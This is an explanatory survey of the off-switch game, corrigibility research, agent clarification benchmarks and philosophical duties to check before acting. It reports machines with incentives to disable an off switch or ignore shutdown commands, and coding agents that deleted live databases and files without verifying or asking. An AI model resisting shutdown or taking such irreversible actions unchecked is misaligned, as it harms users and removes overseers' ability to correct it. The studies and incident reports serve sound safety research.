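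The agent uses its real experience to build a simulator and practices in it. A simulated run ends where the real agent would have to switch to the safe policy, and the agent gets only a cautious estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to stay within the budget when doing so earns more. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent meets its safety limit in every episode of learning, and they tested the method on real hardware. But someone has to supply the safe policy, reset the agent between episodes and know how abruptly the world can change. The limit applies to *expected* harm, so an occasional accident can still happen.

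Other recent methods make similar trade-offs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) samples a limited number of possible versions of the world's dynamics, because checking them all would take too much computation, and requires the agent's plan to be safe in every sampled version. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy its method tries stays within its limits, where T is the number of rounds and δ is the allowed chance of failure in each. To keep the total risk at 1% over 10,000 rounds, δ must be one in a million.

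Another approach is to take only small steps that the agent can probably reverse, or that lead to situations similar to ones it already knows. Each step teaches the agent more about what is safe, so it can go a little farther. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that learning about the environment and widening the safe zone are not separate tasks. Cohen and colleagues compare this kind of protection to the way parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck.

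An agent that takes only reversible steps can't reach outcomes that require an irreversible one, even when those are the only outcomes worth having. It also has to know that a step is reversible before taking it, and it may not know this about a new kind of action.

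## Would a machine unsure of people's wishes always ask?

An agent that hands control to a mentor relies on the mentor's knowledge of what is dangerous. People also know what they want, and a machine that works for them may have no better way to find out than to propose something and see whether they object. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. The worry is that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

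### The game

A machine is considering an action that is worth U to some person. The machine wants whatever is best for that person, but it has only a probability distribution over U, while the person knows U exactly. It has three options:

- Act without asking, which is worth U. This covers any way of bypassing the person, including disabling the off switch.
- Do nothing, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

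A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Proposing is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), and the machine's incentive to propose is

Δ = the average of max(U, 0) − the larger of the average of U and 0

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative and is positive whenever the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. This result is Good's theorem with the person's decision as the observation, and Δ is the value of learning whether U is positive.

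The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If the machine treated being switched off as a random event with a fixed probability, proposing could never beat the better of acting and doing nothing.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will say yes 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but would skip the question if the time and trouble it caused Alice outweighed the gain of 0.5.

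### A machine that may not value the answer

Neth first objects that Rob may not value learning at all, because a real machine may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Exact conditionalization is NP-hard, so a machine can at best approximate it. People who are cautious about risk may also want machines that share their caution.

The objection applies only if Rob makes the final choice. If Alice's "no" cancels the booking automatically, asking gives the better of U and 0 for every possible U, so Rob can't lose by asking and can work this out without averaging or updating anything. Other agents get the same protection by binding themselves before they look. Neth accepts that the objection depends on who acts on the answer, and the second objection applies when Alice's answer takes effect automatically.

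### An answer that may be wrong

Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. In the second example, asking and obeying is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 when ε is above about 1.2%, in which case Rob should book without asking. Nearly all the loss comes from mistaken refusals, because a hotel that Alice wants is worth 45 to her on average and one she doesn't want is worth −5.

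| Range of possible values | Book without asking | Ask and obey, no errors | Ask and obey, 2% errors | Error rate above which booking is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 17.48 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 39.68 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 48.02 | 0.01% |

The more confident Rob is, the fewer errors it takes to make obeying worse than booking. For any error rate above zero, a machine can be confident enough not to ask.

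This is consistent with Good's theorem, because obeying an answer is different from learning it. With an error rate of 2%, a "no" still leaves a 15.5% chance that Alice wants the hotel, and booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. If Rob could listen and then choose, it would book whatever it heard. Listening would be worth 40, the same as booking immediately, so the answer would neither help nor hurt. Obeying is worth less because Rob can't overrule a "no". In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) similarly treat deferring to an expert as preferring to give them "power of attorney" over one's decisions, which requires more than finding their opinions informative.

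Asking can still help Rob when a single answer isn't reliable enough to obey. If Alice's errors are independent, Rob can ask her again after a "no" and cancel only if she says "no" again. This policy is worth about 40.46, more than booking outright. But if Alice is deceiving herself, she will probably make the same mistake twice, and asking again won't help.

Neth grants that it can be reasonable for Rob to ignore a "no" that is probably a mistake, provided Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable. But the game was supposed to keep people safe even if nobody could write down their preferences correctly, and it may be just as hard to write down the right initial probabilities. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that was wrongly confident that people wouldn't mind could go ahead without asking.

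### People who make mostly small mistakes

Neth assumes Alice is equally likely to err whether she would love the hotel or barely notice it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, which makes obeying them safer. If Alice's error in judging the hotel's value is random and follows a bell curve, booking in the second example becomes better than obeying her only when the error's standard deviation reaches about 12. At that point she gives the wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 1.2% in Neth's version.

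A machine should still sometimes refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because its task is already clear and the child couldn't recognize a real problem.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the machine learns what the person wants. The person first makes a series of choices between pairs of options, with some random error. The machine uses these choices to form a belief about her preferences, then decides whether to act, do nothing or ask. The table uses their formula to show how much the machine gains by asking instead of booking a hotel that it expects to be worth 10.

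| Standard deviation of the machine's belief | Person makes no errors | Error with standard deviation 5 | Error with standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (certain) | 0 | −0.23 | −1.59 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.54 | −0.20 |
| 20 | 3.96 | 3.74 | 3.18 |

A machine that is certain never gains by asking, and it loses by asking someone who makes mistakes. If asking also carries a penalty, it won't ask even a perfectly rational person. So a machine must be uncertain to defer to a fallible person, but uncertainty isn't always enough, as the −0.20 shows.

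Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which machines learned from 30 choices each. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, never asked. Three others that tracked their uncertainty, some only approximately, sometimes asked.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same researchers point out that developers often make people pick the better of two answers even when they can't compare them. Someone forced to choose this way may choose differently the next time, so the machine will underestimate how rational they are and have less reason to defer to them. Letting people say that they can't compare the answers would avoid this.

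### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, a machine has written a script to delete some files. Only the machine knows whether the script is in legacy or modern code, and only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the script is worth 0.

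| Value of running the script | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the script is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs legacy scripts without asking and asks only about modern ones. So even a machine that shares the person's goals, and works for someone perfectly rational, shouldn't always ask.

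If the machine could tell the person which kind of script it had written, it could always defer, and the average would rise to 2. Partial remedies, such as better information or a larger set of possible messages, can make the machine ask less often, though Garber and colleagues prove that neither change lowers the average payoff when both sides play as well as possible. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the machine should always ask if the person can see only the first digit. If the person can see the full version number, the machine should ask about only one of the two kinds of script. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 because the person's more precise answers about that kind make it worthwhile to run the other kind without asking.

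Garber and colleagues argue that skipping the question can be a concern even when it leads to a better result, because the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what people care about. They don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Other ways to find out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game the machine can learn about the person's wishes only from the person's decision about the off switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* also argues that a machine that expects to learn people's values by watching them may judge it better to avoid being turned off now and pursue those values later. The machine gains nothing by asking once it has learned all it can.

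That would be harmless if the machine ended up with the right values, but a machine that starts with a wrong model of what people might want, or of how their behavior reveals it, can become confident in the wrong answer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives examples in which programmers' errors in the reward model remove the incentive to obey shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, find that a robot whose model omits something people care about obeys too little, while one whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. They therefore suggest erring toward a more complex model.

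Repeated tasks can also give a machine a reason to ignore a shutdown command. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, consider a machine with 100 rounds to play and two possible actions. If the person responds to the first proposal by telling the machine to shut down, the machine learns that this action is bad, but the other might be good, so it does better to stay on and propose the other one. Letting people answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this, because "shut down" then means that no other action is worth proposing either. Freedman and Gleave add that the machines in their examples usually fail mildly, by pausing or looking for more information, and are unlikely to take the action the person rejected. Questions also take up people's time, and a household robot would be useless if it asked before picking up each mug.

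### Designing for doubt

These results give designers a reason to build machines that represent their uncertainty about people's wishes without exaggerating it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra doubt strengthens its incentive to accept correction but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of options.

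Another approach is to make deference a goal in its own right. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no benefit from the task can outweigh it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* similarly separates deference from the task reward and ranks the goals by strict priority. The machine then obeys even when it thinks the answer is probably a mistake. In the second hotel example, with an error rate of 2%, always asking and obeying would leave Alice 0.32 worse off on average than booking outright. That is a small loss to accept if Rob's probabilities might be badly wrong.

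In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an urgent request to shut down is itself evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so a machine that cared about people's preferences would often want to comply. Like the off-switch theorem, this argument assumes the machine already cares what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a machine a difficult open problem. Neth adds that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility. A developer can train a language model to say it is unsure without giving it any tendency to ask before it acts, and the theorem doesn't predict what such a model will do.

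## Do language-model agents ask and check before they act?

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jer Crane, it was doing a routine job in the *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, with a single command that took nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes the agent's explanation to Crane: "I guessed instead of verifying." The agent also wrote that it hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume, read Railway's documentation or asked Crane first.

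Most of this story comes from Crane's account. Railway's chief executive confirmed that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some details come from the chatbot itself.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of its reasons. A language model asked why it did something writes an explanation that fits the conversation so far, which in this case included a deleted database and an unhappy customer. The log of the agent's commands can confirm that it ran no check, but not whether it thought the volume was probably safe to delete or never considered the question.

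Looking up the volume would have taken seconds. The earlier arithmetic for an unclaimed volume shows that a check this quick is worth making unless the agent is almost certain of the answer. But one case doesn't show how often agents skip worthwhile checks. To measure that, researchers need tasks where they already know what the agent should find out.

### Facts that matter, and facts that only seem to

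*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 such tasks. The agent has to plan something, such as delivery routes or a nursing schedule, from a short request and a set of records. An *operator*, either a person or a simulation, has some facts about the day that the records lack. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but today it is 10:00.

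The operator answers only questions about specific things, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. The agent knows that its first plan will count, though it can revise it twice if the operator rejects it. A plan's *loss* is 1 if the plan is infeasible, meaning nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1.

A solver, which is a program that finds the best plan, calculates how much each hidden fact matters:

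1. It sets up two versions of the problem, one with the fact and one without.
2. It scores each possible plan by its loss in whichever version the plan does worse.
3. It finds the plan with the lowest such score. That score is the fact's *regret*, the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds.

The regret is zero when the same plan is best in both versions, and the information then has no value. In a candy-making task, today's price for glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so its regret is zero. Today's price for maltose changes the best recipe, and its regret is 0.093.

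The benchmark also includes *twins*, which are facts of the same kind as the important ones but with zero regret. For example, in the two-vehicle task, vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 today, but this doesn't change the best plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss when given all the facts | Important facts uncovered | Twins uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
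| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5 to 28% of their plans were infeasible, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three models asked regularly but uncovered important facts only slightly more often than twins. That small advantage disappeared on the 17 largest tasks with exact solutions. On these tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and uncovered 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins.

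The comparison with twins is a little harsh on the models because the solver scores a fact using its true value, which the agent doesn't know before it asks. Asking about Vehicle 2's deadline may have been reasonable, since the deadline could have been 9:00, which might have ruined the plan. Even an ideal agent would therefore uncover some twins. But it would also uncover more of the important facts than these models did, at least on the small tasks, where the models rarely used all their questions.

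Rejections helped the models a great deal. After up to two revisions, the average loss fell to between 0.42 and 0.45 for the three models that asked regularly, and to 0.62 for GLM-5.3 Flash. Using the first plan as a trial works for a schedule that a dispatcher can send back, but not for a deletion that takes effect immediately.

### Calculating what a question is worth

One remedy is to have the agent estimate the value of each question before asking it. Dong and colleagues' agent, which asks whichever question has the highest value after subtracting its cost, gets its estimates from the language model itself:

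1. The model gives a probability to each thing that the user might want.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is.
3. It imagines receiving each answer in turn and states its probabilities again.
4. The agent puts these numbers into the standard value-of-information formula.

Dong and colleagues compared this method with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold. They tuned the simpler rules for each task, but their method matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 settings. In a mix of animal guessing and medical diagnosis, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with the new method and 3.65 with the best simpler rule. With a penalty of 0.20, however, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0.

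An agent with accurate probabilities would ask only when it expected to gain, so it couldn't do worse on average than an agent that never asked. The model must have overestimated the value of its questions, unless the negative score was bad luck.

One possible reason is that nothing forces the model's probabilities in step 3 to be consistent with those in step 1. Suppose it gives two diseases a probability of 50% each, and a right diagnosis earns 10. If it then gives the first disease 70% whether the patient's imagined answer is "yes" or "no", the formula values the question at 7 − 5 = 2. But under Bayes' rule, the updated probabilities must average to the original 50%, so the question's apparent value comes entirely from the model's inconsistency.

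An overconfident agent makes the opposite error and checks too little. If it puts the chance of a live storage volume at one in a million, it values a perfect check at a tenth of a cent. If the true chance is 5%, the check would save $50 on average, because the agent would otherwise delete the volume. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosis, where a mistake matters more.

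The formula also needs a penalty for asking a question and a penalty for making a mistake. The experiments supplied both numbers, but real users seldom do. A question that takes ten seconds to answer may deserve a small penalty in the middle of a conversation and a much larger one if the agent has to wait overnight for the reply. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty, which they describe as a simplification. Their agent also looks only one question ahead, so, like other myopic agents, it can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

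### Training models to ask

Another approach is to train a model to ask useful questions, so that it doesn't have to calculate their value each time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to assist customer-service agents in simulated shops and airlines. After each of the agent's actions, the small model either asks the user a question or stays silent. During training, its reward is

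the average log-probability of each word of the user's true goal after the answer − the same average before the question

If the model gives each word of the goal a probability of 50% before the question and 60% after the answer, the reward is ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. Asking nothing gives a reward of 0, and a distracting exchange can give a negative one.

Averaged over five agents, the trained model asked 1.2 questions per task and raised the success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%. Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions. For the agent they tested, the success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate limit, then leveled off or fell. They suggest that needless exchanges distract the agent from its task. Asking too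 many questions is the opposite of GLM-5.3 Flash's fault, and resembles how o3 tended to order expensive tests when it diagnosed patients alone.

These gains are small partly because the agents had other problems. One of them succeeded on only 18% of tasks even when given the user's full intentions from the start. The reward also measures information gain rather than value, so it can favor useless questions.

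Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate training for *what* to ask and *when* to ask. In one of their examples, a user wants to know a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that asks for "more context" gets the same request back and answers wrongly, while one that asks which period the user means answers correctly.

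The reward for what to ask compares the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply. A frozen copy of the model calculates these probabilities, so the scoring doesn't change as the model learns. The reward for when to ask depends on whether the request is ambiguous. If it is, the model gains 0.3 for asking at least once and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets no bonus for answering without asking.

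With only a prompt telling it that it could ask questions, the underlying model did so for 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones, which is worse than asking at random. The trained version asked questions in response to 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. A version trained without the reward for when to ask did so for 17% of ambiguous requests.

Even the trained model asks many unnecessary questions, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of the requests it asked about would be clear.

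Both studies used simulated users, which can be too helpful. If a simulated user reveals the whole goal in reply to a vague question, the model earns its reward without learning to ask good questions. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a simulated user that gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

To see how real people reply, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. An agent that learned from the simulation would therefore expect people to supply that fact more often than they do. The researchers then used these sessions to build a new simulated operator, which left out the fact 48% of the time, and used it for the main comparison of models.

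### Is the request unclear, or only the next step?

An agent may have little confidence in its next action because the request is vague or because the task is hard, but asking the user only helps with the first problem. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent score both its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request before each step. The uncertainty score runs from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details), and the agent must ask for clarification when this score is 0.5 or more. The method requires changing only the prompt, so it works with models that can't be retrained by anyone but their developer.

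Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in two benchmarks, turning household instructions into ones like "put a mug somewhere". He then scored agents on a combination of how many vague requests they caught and how many of their questions were warranted. Reporting two numbers instead of a single confidence level improved this score by 73% on the household tasks, averaged over five models.

Results still varied widely by model. GPT-5.1 asked about only about 10% of the vague shopping requests, and most of its questions there were about requests that were already clear. GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the vague ones, and 69% of its questions were warranted. GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions was also too high on every benchmark and with every method.

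Average success across all tasks fell slightly, from 28.6% with a single confidence level to 27.0% with the two numbers. In some failures, Matsnev found that agents reasoned at length about whether the request was complete but only briefly about what to do. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that deciding whether to ask may itself lower agents' success.

### Checks that don't depend on the agent's judgment

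An agent that doesn't check its commands can still be safe if other software checks them. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a checker that inspects each command before it runs. It confirms that the command is well formed, that the program it names exists, and that the program's help text lists the options used. In a test on 9,930 commands, the checker caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. A version that left one ambiguous kind of option undecided reduced the false alarms to 7% without missing any more invalid commands. A typical check took less than three milliseconds.

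The false alarms would matter more in practice than in the test, where four-fifths of the commands were invalid. If an agent issued 1,000 commands and only 2% were invalid, the better version would catch about 19 of the 20 invalid ones but also flag about 69 valid ones. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only for the first two kinds of error, which never produced a false alarm in the test, and warning the agent about the rest.

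The way an agent expresses an action can also provide a check. If it asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file and someone has since added a line near the top, the edit overwrites the wrong text. In Althoubi's tests, a one-line shift led to silent damage in 99.1% of cases. If the agent instead quotes the exact text to replace, the edit fails when that text isn't there.

These checks establish only that an action is valid, so a well-formed command to delete the wrong volume would pass. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as approval by text message or email. Railway instead extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The delay, like a backup, allows a mistaken deletion to be undone, which weakens the case for checking first.

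Agents do check their own work once they think they have finished. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. After producing a complete solution, the agents tested it 99.5% of the time, though all ten ran inside the same software, which may have encouraged this. They detected only 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired only 49% of the errors they detected.

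Passing the agent's own tests was weak evidence that a solution was right. The reported rates imply that roughly 31% of the first solutions were right, compared with 52% of those that passed. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model take over after a weaker one had produced a solution, then trained the weaker one to imitate how the stronger one tested and repaired the solution. This raised the success rates of three models by 10 to 17 percentage points.

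### Do newer models do better?

Newer models still delete things they shouldn't. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database it mistook for a test one, and that backups recovered only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described in September a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. News reports can't show whether such mistakes are becoming rarer, because they don't cover the deletions that go well.

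The experiments suggest that more capable models often, but not always, ask better questions. GPT-6.1 Sol, which planned best when it had all the facts, also uncovered the most important facts when it had to ask. When Li and colleagues gave two sizes of model the same training, the larger one asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous requests and the smaller one on about 54%, though the larger one also did so on more of the clear requests. But GLM-5.3 Flash asked roughly a tenth as many questions as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, even though it planned better when both had all the facts. None of these studies compared older and newer versions of the same model on the same tasks, which would most directly test whether newer models do better.

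## Does the moral duty to check first match the value of information?

An engineer who deletes a live storage volume without looking has made a serious mistake, and most people would say the engineer also acted immorally. Ordinary morality includes many duties to check. A driver must look behind the car before reversing, and a journalist must confirm a damaging story before publishing it. In simple cases, the duty to check applies in the same situations where the value of information justifies checking.

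### Jackson's case

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known example in 1991. Holly Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, traces its structure to a 1980 book by Donald Regan. In Jackson's example, Jill, a doctor, is treating a man with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B will partly cure him. Of drugs A and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and on Jill's evidence each is equally likely to be the cure.

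Suppose a partial cure is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000. Giving A or C is worth −450 on average, so Jill should give B, even though she knows that one of the other drugs is better. A perfect test would let her give the right drug and get 100 instead of 80, so the test is worth 20. A test that is right 95% of the time is worth nothing, because giving the drug it picked would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 on average, and she would still give B. She should switch from B only when she is more than about 98.2% sure which drug is the cure.

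The philosopher Michael Zimmerman uses milder figures in his version: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial one and −100 for death. With these figures, the threshold falls to 93.3%.

| Accuracy of the test | Value if death is −1,000 | Value with Zimmerman's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 20 | 10 |

Two tests can be worth running when one isn't. If death is worth −1,000 and the test's errors are independent, running the 95% test twice is worth about 15. If both tests identify the same drug, Jill gives it. Otherwise, she gives B.

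These answers fit most people's moral judgments. Jill must run a perfect test if it takes only a minute, but she needn't run a single test if no result would make her give up B.

Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* compares three views of what a person ought to do. On the Objective View, it is whatever is in fact best. On the Subjective View, it is whatever the person believes is best. On the Prospective View, which Zimmerman defends, it is roughly the option with the highest expected value given the person's evidence. Testing first is one of Jill's options, so on this view she ought to test whenever that has the highest expected value. Jackson's theory is similar but uses the person's probabilities at the time. Lee-Stronach's *Duty and Ignorance* cites Jackson's work as an earlier use of this approach in ethics.

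The Objective View has more trouble explaining why Jill should test. On this view, if A is the cure, she ought to give A, and testing only delays the treatment. In *What kind of perspectivism?*, Kiesewetter (2018) points out that defenders of such a view can still accept particular duties to check. For example, a journalist may have to double-check a claim that she would be free to publish if she knew it was true.

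Smith thinks Zimmerman's argument from Jill's case also counts against his own Prospective View, because people can be unable to work out what their evidence supports. In her example, a doctor named Harry is treating a patient with a tremor. A reliable colleague has told him that doing nothing doesn't maximize expected value. But Harry has no probabilities for any outcome, and either of the two treatments might leave the patient without the use of a hand. Smith holds that a conscientious doctor would do nothing, which is wrong according to the Prospective View. Zimmerman replied in *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), where he revised his view significantly.

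Harry's obvious next step is to ask the colleague for the probabilities. With the ones Smith supplies in a footnote, doing nothing is worth −24 and one of the treatments is worth 7, so asking would be worth at least 31 to a doctor who would otherwise do nothing. Smith has to stipulate that Harry can't get an answer. The dispute is about what to do when no more information is available, so it doesn't affect the agreement about when to seek it.

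### Can a theory of duties use the same calculation?

In Jill's case, the numbers measure how good the outcomes are. Many moral theories start instead from duties, such as the duty to keep promises, and don't judge acts only by their results.

These theories need probabilities too. Smith's *Subjective Rightness* gives an example in which a plane has hit a skyscraper and a security guard, Pete, must tell people how to get out. He has a duty to save their lives, and he thinks the stairs have a 50% chance of working and the elevators 20%. The duty alone doesn't determine which route he should choose when neither is certain to work, but clearly he should choose the stairs. Suppose he could first call the control room and find out whether the elevators will keep running. If the stairs have a 50% chance whether or not the elevators run, calling raises the chance of saving everyone from 50% to 60%.

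Promises can work in the same way. W. D. Ross at first held that a person who promises to return a book has done their duty if it arrives, however carelessly they packed it. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, argues that the duty is to do whatever gives the best prospect of keeping the promise. Someone unsure of the address would then have a duty to look it up.

Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that subjective theories of duty, such as those of H. A. Prichard and the later Ross, can't explain why people have a duty to check before they act. In these theories, people's duties depend on what they believe. For example, their duty is to do what they believe is keeping a promise.

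Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, quotes her main example. Claire, a human resources manager, has to lay someone off. Justice is best served if she lays off the person she believes is least productive. If she has no belief about that, the second-best solution is to lay off the person she believes was hired most recently, who is Max. She could find out who is least productive, and it seems clear that she should. Smith's argument that a subjective theory can't require this goes roughly as follows:

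1. Each duty has a *deontic value*, which measures how weighty it is. Claire has a duty to investigate only if she believes that doing so will lead her to produce the most deontic value.
2. If she investigates, she will have a duty to lay off the least productive person. If she doesn't, she will have a duty to lay off Max. She will do her duty in either case.
3. Her choice about investigating creates the later duty, just as making a promise creates a duty to keep it.
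4. Fulfilling a duty that one has created has no positive value, although breaking it has negative value.
5. Both options are therefore worth 0, and Claire has no duty to investigate.

A second example supports step 4. Kate asks Devon to look after her cat, and Fred asks him to look after his goldfish. Either friend can easily find someone else. Breaking a promise about the cat would be worse, so that promise would create the weightier duty. But Devon has no reason to prefer making it. If keeping promises had positive value, people would have a reason to make weighty promises.

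Swenson accepts this about promises but denies that Claire's case is similar. He argues that each kind of duty has an ideal, which people can fall short of while still doing their duty. An employer who can't afford a living wage does nothing wrong by paying as much as possible, but it is still regrettable that the workers don't get a living wage. If Claire lays off Max without investigating, that is regrettable too, so she has fallen short of the ideal of just layoffs. The ideal for promises is to keep every promise one makes. Devon meets it equally well with the cat or the goldfish, and would also meet it by promising nothing.

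The reply is harder to apply when ideals conflict. In another of Swenson's cases, Daisy has promised to give a lecture, and her daughter is seriously ill. If Daisy looks for the best clinic, she will find one far away and have to break her promise; otherwise, she can use the local clinic and give the lecture. Swenson adds a principle that the more significant ideal takes priority, so Daisy should look. He admits that his two principles won't cover every case, but he expects that suitable principles can always be found, because a duty to investigate is itself evidence about the deontic values.

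Lee-Stronach objects that Swenson's account leaves too much undefined. If Claire could learn who was least productive only by invading her employees' privacy, it isn't clear whether investigating would bring her closer to the ideal of just layoffs. The account also gives no guidance when an investigation might produce the wrong answer.

Lee-Stronach's own solution is to calculate the value of information in deontic terms. Laying off the right person counts as 0 and laying off the wrong one as −1. Claire may not believe outright that either Max or his colleague Mina is less productive, but she can still think the two possibilities about equally likely. Without investigating, the expected value of her choice is about −0.5. A 99% accurate investigation would raise it to −0.01, so investigating is worth about 0.49. A 60% accurate one would be worth only about 0.1. An invasion of privacy that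 counted as −0.6 would outweigh either benefit. No outcome has positive value, so the calculation is consistent with the point about created duties.

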